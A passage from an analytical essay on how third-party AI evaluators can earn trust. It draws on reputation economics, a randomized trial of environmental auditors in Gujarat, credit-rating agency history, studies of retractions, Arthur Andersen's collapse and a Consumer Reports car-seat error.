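Other income disciplines a rater only if the rater would lose that income along with its reputation. Donations that arrive whatever the evaluator writes lower G by making it less dependent on developers, but they don't give it more to lose. Fees from many smaller customers who buy its reports because they trust them reduce that dependence and also give it more to lose. Few organisations build frontier models, so an evaluator that specialises in testing those models may struggle to find such customers.

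Cole and Cooley are more optimistic in *Rating Agencies*. In their model, reputation keeps ratings sound even when the issuer pays. This needn't conflict with the result from Mathis and colleagues, who also find that reputation can work under the right conditions. But Cole and Cooley still find a distortion, because whoever buys a rating doesn't have to reveal it. A developer could commission three evaluations and publish only the most favorable, which would mislead the public even if all three evaluators were honest.

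### Telling the audience what it expects

Concern for reputation can itself make a source less accurate. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, 2005) studies news outlets whose quality the audience can't observe directly. When an outlet reports something surprising, the audience can't be sure whether the report is true or the outlet is inaccurate, so it trusts the outlet somewhat less. An outlet that wants to seem accurate therefore has a reason to shade its reports toward what its audience already believes. As Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* explains, this bias doesn't require readers who want flattery, reporters with an agenda or pressure from politicians.

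Suppose an audience is 80% sure that a new AI model is safe, and thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or useless (no better than a coin toss). If the evaluator reports that the model is safe, the audience's confidence that the evaluator is excellent rises from 50% to 62%. If it reports danger, that confidence falls to 29%, so an excellent evaluator loses standing by reporting a real danger.

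Later evidence can restore the incentive to report truthfully. If the danger becomes plain to everyone, the audience's belief that an evaluator that reported it is excellent rises to 67%, while the same belief about an evaluator that reported safety drops to zero. With these numbers, and an audience that takes reports at face value, the truthful report is better for the evaluator's reputation if the truth has more than about a one-in-three chance of coming out.

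Gentzkow and Shapiro likewise predict less bias where consumers get independent evidence of the truth, and find that competition between independently owned outlets can reduce it. A summary of their paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006), adds that bias should be worse on stories whose outcomes take a long time to become known. Examples include whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2002 and whether an AI model could one day escape its developer's control.

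An evaluator could shade its reports in either direction. Developers and investors may expect a model to be safe, but an evaluator whose donors and readers worry about AI catastrophe has an audience that expects alarming results. A reassuring report would put that evaluator's reputation at more risk than an alarming one. VoxEU's *Do reputational concerns lead to reliable ratings* gives Mariano's related point about credit raters, that worrying about reputation isn't the same as worrying about reliable ratings.

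### Twenty-eight findings

If later evidence makes honesty worthwhile for an evaluator, it matters how much evidence the evaluator needs. Its reliability can be modeled as the unknown share of its findings that are right. Someone who knows nothing about the evaluator might start with a uniform prior, which treats every reliability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n checked findings with no error, the probability that its reliability exceeds 90% is 1 − 0.9ⁿ⁺¹. This probability first exceeds 95% at n = 28.

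An evaluator that publishes two checkable findings a year would need 14 years to get there, while one that publishes 56 a year would need six months. The second gets there sooner, even if it is no better than the first, because it makes more claims that events or other testers can prove wrong. "The risk of catastrophe is very low" is hardly checkable, because almost any estimate is compatible with a catastrophe not happening. A forecast that a model will fail a named set of tasks, or that a particular attack will get past its safeguards, can be settled in weeks.

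The figure of 28 applies only if the evaluator makes no errors. With one error, it needs 45 checked findings in total, which takes more than 22 years at two a year. And 90% is a modest standard for judgements about dangerous technology. Being 95% sure that reliability exceeds 99% takes 298 checked findings without an error.

Other assumptions make the wait shorter. Few readers start from a uniform prior, because they know something about the people involved. A reader who counts the founders' earlier work as equal to eight checked findings needs only 20 more. But the calculation also treats each finding as a separate test. If an evaluator runs 56 tests on one model with one harness, a fault in that harness could make all 56 results wrong. Even if all 56 are right, they don't show that the evaluator's next harness will work. Six months is therefore the best case, and to come close to it an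 evaluator would have to spread its findings over different models and methods.

### Easy claims and costly ones

A deeper problem with counting past findings is that it assumes they resemble the next one, but the honesty condition gives a reason why they might not. The evaluator in the first example, with a 50% chance of exposure, will be truthful whenever the temptation is below 45 and lenient whenever it is above. Its record on small matters could be spotless for years, identical to that of an evaluator that never gives way, until a report could delay an important launch.

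Suppose a reader thinks an evaluator is equally likely to be principled or opportunistic, and that both kinds are right 95% of the time on questions where the right answer wouldn't hurt their interests. Twenty-eight correct findings on such questions then leave the reader's confidence that the evaluator is principled at 50%. Now suppose that when the right answer would hurt its interests, a principled evaluator gives it 95% of the time and an opportunist 20%. One such answer raises the reader's confidence to 83%, and a second raises it to 96%. The figures are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on them. A reader can judge an evaluator's competence from findings that carry no risk for it, but needs findings that hurt its interests to judge whether it stays honest when it has something to lose.

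Competence doesn't carry over automatically either. An evaluator that predicts coding performance well may have no special skill at detecting deception or judging biological risk. *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding* (Rasmusen, 2012) extended Klein and Leffler's model to firms with several products and found that a firm can carry its reputation from one product to another only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. This result is about firms that sell goods and may not transfer neatly to evaluators, but it is a useful reason not to assume that an organisation with a good reputation in one field is reliable in everything it publishes.

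Costly findings are rare, and an evaluator may go years without one if the models it tests happen to be safe. It could also be tempted to appear to have made one by harshly criticizing, in public, a developer that was never going to give it work.

### What a non-expert can check

The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a non-expert can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

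**Arguments.** A novice usually can't judge an expert's premises, but can sometimes see whether the expert answers objections. If one expert replies to every objection and the other keeps leaving objections unanswered, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first has superior expertise. He admits that the inference is delicate, because a well-coached witness can look better informed than he is. An evaluator can offer this kind of evidence from its first report by publishing its reasoning and replying to critics.

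Having more experts on one side strengthens the evidence only if they are at least partly independent. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once you know the guru's opinion, a follower's agreement adds no evidence, because the follower would have agreed whether the guru was right or wrong. A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if that expert is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false.

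This matters for AI evaluators that rely on the same material from a developer. Suppose one evaluator's favourable report quadruples the odds that a system is safe, which takes a reader from 50% to 80% confidence. A second, independent report of the same strength would take the reader to 94%. If both evaluators relied on the same flawed benchmark scores, the reader should stay at 80%. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that the general principle isn't always true and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Even so, two reports that would share any error in the developer's data are clearly worth less than two that wouldn't.

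A new organisation can rely on other people's appraisals and credentials by hiring staff with strong records or submitting its methods to outside review. Goldman regards appraisals and credentials as another form of agreement among experts, so they have the same weakness. If a field's leading figures share a mistake, the people they certify may share it too.

Goldman thinks an expert's **interests** are often among the easier things for a novice to find out. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may sponsor research on drugs they already expect to succeed, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone cheated. But the sponsor is still useful to know, even for a reader who knows nothing else about the study. A bias that a whole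 field shares is much harder to see. For example, evaluators with different funders might still come from the same small circle and hold the same views about AI.

Goldman says track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice can use them because a claim that only experts can assess today may become one that everybody can assess later. In 2000 hardly anyone could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. A source that is repeatedly right about such claims deserves to be believed about the next one. Eclipse predictions are unusually easy to check because they have a fixed date and a clear outcome, while a claim about what an AI model might have done under other conditions may never be settled.

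### Several reputations at once

Goldman's novice is one person with one question, but an evaluator has to satisfy developers, regulators, other researchers and the public, who don't all want the same thing. *Reputation and Public Administration* (Carpenter and Krause, 2012) defines an organisation's reputation as a set of beliefs about its capacities, intentions, history and mission, held across a network of audiences. Carpenter, writing about government agencies, separates four kinds of reputation. An agency has a performance reputation for getting its job done, a technical one for skill and sound methods, a procedural one for following proper rules, and a moral one for having decent aims and protecting the people it is supposed to protect.

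Procedural reputation is the fastest kind for an AI evaluator to earn, perhaps within a year. The evaluator can publish its contract terms, funding and conflict-of-interest rules, state before each test what result would count as a failure, and publicly keep to these commitments. A technical reputation can also come fairly quickly, because other specialists can judge a method without waiting for later events. When METR published three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol and called none of them robust, researchers could see at once that it understood the limits of its own test.

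A moral reputation takes longer to build. An evaluator can begin by turning down money from the companies it tests, but publishing an unwelcome report that harmed its own interests is stronger evidence, and it may have to wait for a chance to do that. A performance reputation takes the longest because the evaluator has to be right about what AI systems can and will do, which makes the 28 findings relevant again.

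These reputations can also conflict. A developer will think well of an evaluator that keeps the developer's secrets, and will probably give it better access next time. But each secret makes the evaluator's findings harder for others to check, which lowers p and gives the public less reason to believe them.

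## Experiments on who pays the auditor and on admitting error

In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants choose and pay their own environmental auditors. In bond markets, this arrangement is called "issuer-pays", because the company that issues a bond pays for its own credit rating. The state regulator wants to know how much a plant pollutes, while the plant wants a report that puts it within the legal limits. An auditor in this position does have a reputation to protect, but most of its customers will pay for an auditor known to be lenient.

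In 2009 and 2010 a group of economists changed the arrangement for about half the eligible plants in two cities and kept it for the rest. Their trial is probably the best evidence on how to pay an auditor, because they chose the plants at random and could compare the auditors' figures with independent measurements.

### The trial in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system with strict formal rules. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report. But plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

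The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in Ahmedabad and Surat. At the 233 plants in the treatment group, the researchers picked the auditor at random, and the auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool regardless of the findings. Staff from independent engineering colleges visited unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the fee also depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit, and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

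Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at some of the plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles, with 73% in a narrow band just below it. The colleges found that 59% were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

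Auditors at plants in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to file a false reading of this kind, but they didn't stop altogether. For particles, they still reported 39% of these plants in the band just below the limit, while the colleges found 14% there.

Several audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant in the treatment group than at a plant that had hired it directly. The reform therefore didn't work just by replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. When the researchers used the gap between the auditors' and the colleges' readings instead, the difference within firms was in the same direction but too imprecise to be conclusive. Anyone who had checked such a firm's work only at treatment-group plants would have badly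 overestimated its honesty elsewhere. An AI evaluator's record on work that a foundation paid for may likewise be weak evidence of how it will behave when a developer pays.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution in the treatment group was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary from plant to plant. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was only slightly over. The size of the fall is uncertain, because a few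 very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. With the most extreme 1% of readings capped, the fall is 0.11 standard deviations.

The trial tested all the changes as one package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some would fail alone. If a pool paid the auditors but plants still chose them, plants would keep looking for lenient ones. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could take the extra money without doing better audits. If auditors were checked but not randomly assigned, lenient ones would still be more likely to be rehired.

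The effect of the accuracy bonus is the easiest to separate from the others, because the bonus began a year after the other changes. When it started, auditors' pollution readings for plants in the treatment group rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the trend. This is weaker evidence than the main result, since it assumes that nothing else changed at the same time. The trial therefore supports proposals to pay AI evaluators from a common fund only if someone other than the developer also picks the evaluator and someone else checks its work.

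The reform seems to have been worth the money. Duflo and colleagues put the extra cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefit from cleaner air and water at about $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people doing the checks began colluding with the auditors. They knew of no market in which the audited company doesn't hire its own auditor, so they had no older example to consult.

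### Honest auditors in a dishonest market

A few auditors in Gujarat were accurate even under the old system. *What Does Reputation Buy?* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms at plants that had hired them directly. Fifteen reported less pollution than the colleges found, and for seven of those the difference was statistically significant. The worst firm was off by 1.5 standard deviations, and the best showed no clear bias.

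Surprisingly, accurate firms found customers, and they seem to have charged more than the others. A firm at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12% more than one at the 25th, though with only 17 firms the difference could easily be chance. The more accurate firm's clients also received about 22% fewer costly penalties, such as closure orders, and this link is statistically stronger. The head of the regulator said that the board knew which auditors were good, so a fairly clean plant could hire one of them to show that it had little to hide.

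If this explanation is right, reputation worked in Gujarat, but only for plants that wanted the regulator to know the truth. Dirtier plants could hire another auditor. A developer confident in its model might likewise choose a demanding evaluator, so choosing a lenient one would suggest that a developer lacked that confidence. Regulators could draw that inference only if they knew which evaluators were demanding, as the board in Gujarat apparently did.

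### Who pays for a bond rating

Nobody has run a comparable trial on credit rating agencies. Economists have instead studied changes that happened for other reasons, and the results are harder to interpret because the changes weren't random.

Moody's switched from charging investors for its ratings to charging bond issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's gave higher ratings than S&P while it was the only one charging issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until the gap disappeared. A general improvement in bond safety can't explain this, because it would have raised Moody's ratings too.

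Jiang and colleagues estimate that the average rise was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest a company paid by roughly a tenth of a percentage point. That was worth $51,000 a year to the issuer in 1974, though it is tiny compared with the rating failures of 2008. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or had lower credit quality. This is the study's most persuasive finding, since an innocent change of method would probably have affected other bonds too. But the study can't show which agency was closer to the truth before 1974, and S&P may have been too strict when investors were paying.

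More competition may not make rating agencies stricter, even though it would let investors ignore a lax one. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied Fitch's growth into a serious third competitor to S&P and Moody's. As Fitch grew, the two older agencies' ratings went up and matched the yields that investors demanded on the bonds less closely. Klein and Leffler's theory predicts something like this, because competition reduces the future income that an honest agency would lose by cheating. Fitch's growth wasn't an experiment, however, so another change in the industry at the same time may have caused the result.

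The arrival of Egan-Jones, a small agency that investors pay, had the opposite effect. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk. According to CFA Institute's summary of the study (2014), the market also reacted more when S&P changed its ratings.

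The two results are compatible if a new agency's effect depends on who it sells to. An issuer who disliked its rating from S&P could take its business to Fitch, so as Fitch grew, S&P risked losing more business by rating strictly. Egan-Jones didn't compete for the issuers' fees, but it gave investors a second opinion that could expose a lenient rating from S&P. In terms of the honesty condition, Fitch raised the gain from leniency, while Egan-Jones raised the chance of exposure. By this reasoning, a second AI evaluator would do more good if someone other than the developer paid it to examine the same model than if it competed for the developer's contract.

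One weakness of Xia's design is that Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover and when. It may have picked companies just as they were becoming riskier or more newsworthy, when S&P would have been watching them more closely anyway. But *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* supports the idea that coverage itself matters. After Egan-Jones began rating a company, the company's managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news, and the effect was stronger where issuer-paid agencies tended to inflate their ratings.

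Competition for issuers doesn't always lower standards either. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* found that competition weakened any tendency to inflate governments' ratings. This may be partly because much of the information about a country's finances is public, so outsiders can notice an inflated rating more easily.

*Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared Egan-Jones, which investors pay, with three agencies paid by issuers, and found that neither way of paying produced stricter or more accurate ratings overall. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, while Fitch was more lenient and no more accurate. Who pays an agency is therefore a poor guide, by itself, to the quality of its ratings. This doesn't contradict Xia, since S&P may have been so accurate partly because Egan-Jones was publishing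 ratings of the same companies.

Investors have interests too, since one who already owns a bond may prefer a high rating for it. Columbia Law School's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) describes an experiment in which the client's position biased participants' ratings, although the bias was smaller when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. Donors could bias an AI evaluator in a similar way, and the experiment suggests that knowledgeable readers would reduce that bias.

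### Does admitting a mistake cost trust?

An evaluator that has published something false can admit it or hope that nobody notices. In Maier's surveys, American newspapers corrected only about 2% of the stories in which sources had found errors. Three studies bear on whether staying silent is in a publisher's interest, and at first they seem to give three different answers.

The experiment in *The Corrections Dilemma* (Joshua Freitag and colleagues, 2023) found that readers were better informed but less trusting after a correction. The researchers showed 2,862 Americans a mock Twitter feed with a story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who had become an executioner for the Islamic State. The real CBC had retracted its reporting on the man's claims. The researchers then showed each participant a second feed, randomly assigned to contain CBC's retraction, an outsider's message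 questioning the story, both or neither.

The retraction greatly reduced belief in the false claim. Among people who saw neither message, 63% thought the claim was accurate, compared with 53% of those who saw only the outsider's doubts and 19% of those who saw only the retraction. Trust in CBC fell by 0.11 points on a four-point scale after the retraction, and by 0.06 after the outsider's message. In standardised terms, the retraction improved accuracy by more than seven times as much as it reduced trust.

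Participants who saw both messages trusted CBC less than those who saw only the outsider's, and the order of the messages made no measurable difference. But CBC tweeted that its reporting "fell short of our standards", while the outsider only asked why anyone had relied on such a source. Some of the lost trust may therefore have come from learning for certain that the story was bad, which would have happened whoever confirmed it. The researchers also measured trust immediately, for one story from an outlet that most Americans don't know well, so they can't say whether CBC would have recovered, or even benefited, after a year of such honesty.

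In science, admitting an error seems to reduce trust much less, as measured roughly by other researchers' citations. In *The Retraction Penalty*, Lu, Jin and colleagues (2013) used a database of more than 26 million articles to study how a retraction affects the author's earlier, unretracted papers. They followed 45,039 such papers by 1,737 authors and matched them with papers from the same field and year that had been cited at the same rate until the retraction.

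When someone else exposed the error, the earlier papers lost an average of 6.9% of their citations a year, and the loss grew to 12.5% after five years. Because the authors had about 26 earlier papers each, these small losses added up to nearly as many citations as the retracted paper itself lost. When the authors reported the error themselves, their earlier work had no statistically significant loss. Readers abandoned the retracted paper at about the same rate in both cases, so they took the retraction into account either way but seem to have judged the author differently.

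This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of confessing. Only about 22% of retractions were self-reported, and an author who has invented data is unlikely to report it. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that self-reported errors may have carried no penalty because they were more innocuous or easier to explain. In their study, scientists who reported their own errors kept their standing, but scientists who admit to something worse might not.

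The most favorable result for admitting error comes from *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right* (Ebersole, Axt and Nosek, 2016), which surveyed 4,786 American adults. They rated an imaginary Researcher X who had published an interesting finding, then rated X again after each of eight possible events. If X failed to reproduce the finding and published the failure, ratings of X's ethics rose by 0.44 standard deviations and ratings of X's ability by 0.26. If X dismissed the failure, ethics ratings fell by 0.29 and ability ratings by 0.34. People thought more highly of X's ethics after X published the failure than after another scientist confirmed that X was right.

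Ebersole and colleagues put the same questions to 313 psychology researchers, who answered much as the public did. The main difference was that researchers were more forgiving of a scientist who published a finding and never followed it up. The sample of researchers was small and not representative, but it shows no sign of a large gap between experts and the public. These results count against the idea that the findings above differ only because experts reward honesty about error while the public punishes the error.

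Other differences between the designs explain more. Most people in Freitag and colleagues' comparison group had no reason to think the CBC story was wrong, so the experiment measured the harm from revealing an error that would otherwise have stayed hidden. Every author in Lu and colleagues' study had a retraction on record, and they differed in whether they or someone else had reported the problem. Ebersole and colleagues' respondents read in the same survey about X admitting the failure and X dismissing it, which made honesty stand out. Outside a survey, people rarely see what a source would have done if it had been less honest.

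The kind of error also matters. Bad luck alone can lead a careful scientist to publish a finding that later fails to replicate, whereas CBC said that its work had been substandard. People can also easily approve of an imaginary researcher when nothing depends on their answer. *Self-correction in science* notes that a failed replication seems to affect actual citations far less than a retraction does, if at all. Scientists may admire a colleague's candour without changing how they use the colleague's work.

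The studies suggest that admitting an error usually lowers trust a little if the audience would never have found out. If the error is going to come out anyway, a source is probably better off reporting it before someone else does, at least among specialists. None of the studies shows a source gaining trust in practice by admitting a mistake. For an AI evaluator, the small loss of trust still seems worth accepting, because a retraction does so much to correct what people believe, and an evaluation is meant to give people accurate beliefs.

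That loss may be larger for a young organisation. Jin, Jones and colleagues (2018) found in *The Reverse Matthew Effect* that eminent scientists lost few citations to their earlier work when a paper they had co-written was retracted. Less eminent co-authors lost many more, especially if they had worked with someone eminent. A simple calculation shows why one error matters more when the record is short. Suppose a reader again starts from a uniform prior about an evaluator's reliability. After four correct findings and no errors, the reader should give the next finding an 83% chance of being right. One error lowers that to 71%. After 98 correct findings, one error lowers it only from 99% to 98%.

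New evaluators are therefore the most tempted to hide their first mistake. If a new evaluator publishes a joint report with a famous developer or a government institute and the report turns out to be wrong, readers may well put most of the blame on the new evaluator.

### Few clients, secret evidence and a moving subject

None of these studies tests an organisation like an AI evaluator, which has only a few companies to examine, often sees evidence that others are not allowed to see, and assesses products that change within months.

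The Gujarat reform is harder to copy in AI because there are few developers. In Gujarat, dozens of firms audited hundreds of plants, so a firm lost little by offending one plant. Even if a regulator assigned AI evaluators to developers at random, each evaluator would soon meet the same developers again and would have a reason to stay on good terms with them.

Random checks are also much less likely to catch an evaluator that publishes few reports. An auditor in Gujarat who falsified ten readings, each with an independent 20% chance of a check, had an 89% chance that the colleges would repeat at least one of them. At the same rate, an AI evaluator that slanted both of its two reports in a year would have only a 36% chance of being checked. To raise this to 89%, someone would have to repeat about two-thirds of all evaluations.

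Repeating an AI evaluation may also be impossible without the developer's help. The colleges could take a sample from the same pipe, bond investors can watch prices and defaults, and scientists can usually read the paper they are criticising. A second AI evaluator might need the same unreleased model and internal documents as the first. Secrecy also affects the decision whether to admit an error, because revealing an error that no outsider can find lowers trust. An evaluator might not be free to explain what went wrong if that would disclose something it had promised to keep confidential. None of the three studies of admitted error includes a source that had to correct itself without giving its reasons.

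Findings about AI may also be harder to check because tests can go out of date quickly. Half the checks at the treatment plants took place within ten days of the audit, and the colleges used the same methods as the auditors to measure the same pollutants in both years. A test that separates strong AI models from weak ones may be too easy a year later, so a second evaluator might have to check a finding with a different test and then argue about which test was better. Lu and colleagues found that the penalty for an error someone else had exposed was largest five or more years after the retraction. By then, an AI evaluator may be using tests that have little in common with the one that failed.

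## Raters, auditors and product testers that gained or lost authority

Young AI evaluators lack a long track record, but a long record doesn't guarantee that a source will keep its authority, and new sources can sometimes gain authority without one. Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm founded in Chicago in 1913, was by the 1990s one of the few firms that audited nearly all large American companies, and investors and lenders took its signature as a sign that a company's accounts were sound. It collapsed in 2002, less than a year after its worst scandal became public. The credit rating agencies had histories about as long and made mistakes that did far more damage, but they are still in business. The crash-test programme Euro NCAP and the investigative group Bellingcat each won a serious audience within a few years of starting.

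### Arthur Andersen and Enron

For decades, the firm told its recruits that its founder had made its name by refusing a railway company's demand that he approve misleading accounts. He answered that there wasn't enough money in Chicago to make him do it. He lost the client, and the railway soon went bankrupt. If the story is true, it is a good example of a costly finding.

By 2000 Andersen was also selling a lot of advice to the companies it audited. The energy company Enron paid it $25 million that year for auditing and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 a group of Andersen partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that fees from Enron could reach $100 million a year, and decided to keep it. A month later, after Enron complained about an Andersen specialist who had objected to some of its accounting, Andersen removed the specialist from Enron matters.

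Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits by nearly $600 million over four years, and it filed for bankruptcy in December. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts for all four years. That autumn, Andersen's Houston staff had also shredded large numbers of Enron documents as the Securities and Exchange Commission was beginning to investigate. Prosecutors indicted Andersen in March 2002, a jury convicted it of obstructing justice in June, and by the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 2005 because the jury instructions were faulty, but little of the firm remained by then.

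Hundreds of clients had left Andersen before the verdict. Some had presumably stopped trusting it, but clients that still trusted it also had a reason to leave, because an indicted auditor might soon be unable to sign their accounts. An earlier scandal suggests that lost trust alone would not have driven so many away. In June 2001 Andersen had paid a $7 million penalty over its audits of the company Waste Management, and clients did not leave in comparable numbers.

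Enron's fees made up less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, which was more than $9 billion in 2001. The firm depended so little on Enron, and had so much to lose, that it should have been strict. But much of the power to be strict lay with partners in Houston, for whom Enron was a very important client, while a scandal would harm some 85,000 people around the world. An AI evaluator could have the same problem if one developer provides a small share of its total income but almost all of one team's work.

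Consulting increased the temptation, though a $25 million audit fee alone was probably enough to make those partners reluctant to lose the account. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 nevertheless banned auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and it created a public board to inspect their work.

### The rating agencies and the regulatory licence

White (2009), an economist and former federal regulator, told the Senate that excessively optimistic ratings of subprime mortgage securities by Moody's, S&P and Fitch had played a central role in the financial crisis. The agencies still kept most of their customers, contrary to what a simple theory of reputation would predict.

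The law professor Frank Partnoy had worked out a reason well before the crisis, in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999). He began by observing that the rating agencies had become richer and more important since the mid-1970s, although they had failed to foresee a series of defaults and sudden collapses in credit, from Orange County in California to banks and governments in Southeast Asia. If they were selling accurate information, these failures should have lost them business.

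Partnoy argues that credit rating agencies were mostly selling what he calls a regulatory licence. He explains it with an imaginary company, Upton Sinclair, Inc., that rates meat. At first, shoppers pay for its ratings, directly or through the price of the meat, only as long as the ratings are accurate. Then the Department of Agriculture rules that people may buy only meat with a Grade A seal, and that only a few approved raters may award one. Sellers now need the seal even if no shopper believes in it. Upton can award it to meat padded with fat and filler and still keep its income, as long as its reputation with the department is good enough to keep it approved.

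The honesty condition from the theory of reputation gives an idea of how much difference this could make. In the earlier example, an evaluator earned 10 a year from being trusted, and a lenient report brought in 20 but cost it 45 on average. Suppose a rule now guarantees the evaluator 8 of that 10 regardless of its reputation. Its honesty and its chance of getting caught haven't changed, but exposure now costs it only 2 a year, so the expected loss falls to 9 and the lenient report becomes profitable.

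American regulators created such licences in two stages. In 1931 the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, let banks value bonds rated BBB or higher at their purchase price, but made them write down bonds with lower ratings. In 1936 he banned banks from buying speculative bonds and referred them to the rating manuals to identify these. More than half of the roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds failed the test. Companies then began to seek ratings before issuing bonds.

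The second stage began in 1973, when the SEC started using ratings in its rules on how much capital stockbrokers must hold. It accepted ratings only from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization", a term it didn't define. In practice this froze the list of acceptable agencies. Hundreds of later rules on banks, pensions and insurance also relied on ratings.

Partnoy thinks it is no coincidence that the agencies prospered after each stage. The timing is weaker evidence than he suggests, because both stages followed a financial crisis. He notes that merchants wanted credit information more after the crisis of 1837, so demand for ratings might have risen in the 1930s and 1970s without any new rules. The 1936 ban is stronger evidence because it set a clear cutoff. A writer on bonds observed soon afterwards that a bond rated below BBB could almost never be sold to a bank.

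He also points to financial contracts whose payouts depended on a bond's rating. The parties could have used the bond's credit spread instead, which is the extra interest investors demand for holding it rather than a safe government bond. Spreads change daily and should already reflect any information in a published rating, so anyone who wanted information would have used the spread. His only contrasting example, a deal offered in Hong Kong that didn't rely on ratings, isn't enough to show how less regulated markets behave.

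Defenders of the agencies replied that ratings did predict default. A study of bonds from 1900 to 1943 found a default rate of 10% among bonds Moody's gave its top grade and over 40% among those it rated Ba, the grade just below investment grade. Partnoy answers that the agencies often changed a rating after the bad news was public, which improves their statistics without helping anyone who has to decide today. Both sides may be right, because a rating can be useless to a bond trader who watches prices all day but useful to a small pension fund with no analysts.

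Partnoy's own later evidence poses a more serious difficulty for him. In *Statement of Professor Frank Partnoy*, Partnoy (2009) told the SEC that private contracts, loan documents and investment guidelines had also come to depend on ratings, and that people relied on them "even when they know better". He treats this reliance as a problem that spread from the regulations. But two parties to a contract need a trigger that both will recognise, and a well-known rating is convenient for that even if neither thinks much of it. Critics of The New York Times could similarly say that everyone starts from it because everyone else does. So the law is probably not the only thing that can keep a discredited source in use.

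Congress tried to remove the legal part of the problem in 2010 by telling federal regulators to stop relying on credit ratings. Years later, many rules still referred to ratings, and the large rating agencies were still very profitable.

Legal demand alone can't explain why the rating agencies survived and Andersen didn't, because the law also requires public companies to have an auditor. A company that lost faith in Andersen could quickly hire another large firm, whereas the big rating agencies had all misjudged the same securities and the rules recognised few others. Designation seems most dangerous when people who are required to use a source have no good alternative.

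American workplace regulators avoided some of this danger with safety testing. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1901 to test electrical appliances and other products, and by the early 1920s consumers relied on its label although no regulation supported it. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration later named it and one other laboratory in its rules, which one critic called a monopoly. The regulator then opened the work to any laboratory that met published criteria, and there were ten by July 1993. But having more testers also makes it easier for a manufacturer to avoid a strict one, just as issuers could more easily avoid a strict rating agency when Fitch grew. Lawmakers who license AI verifiers will have to choose between the risk of a monopoly and the risk that developers pick lenient verifiers, unless someone other than the developer chooses the verifier.

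### The car seats that failed at the wrong speed

Partnoy mentions Consumer Reports, an American magazine that tests household products and cars, as a rater that kept its reputation for a long time without help from regulation. No rule required anyone to keep reading it when it made a serious mistake. Its nonprofit publisher, Consumers Union, accepts no outside advertising or free samples and gets most of its income from subscriptions.

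On 4 January 2007 *Consumer Reports* published crash tests of 12 infant car seats and reported that only two were worth buying. KPBS's *'Consumer Reports' Retracts Car-Seat Critique* (2007) gives the headline as "What if this Were Your Child?", printed under photographs of a seat coming apart. The magazine had meant to simulate one car hitting another from the side at 38 miles per hour, the speed at which the government tests cars.

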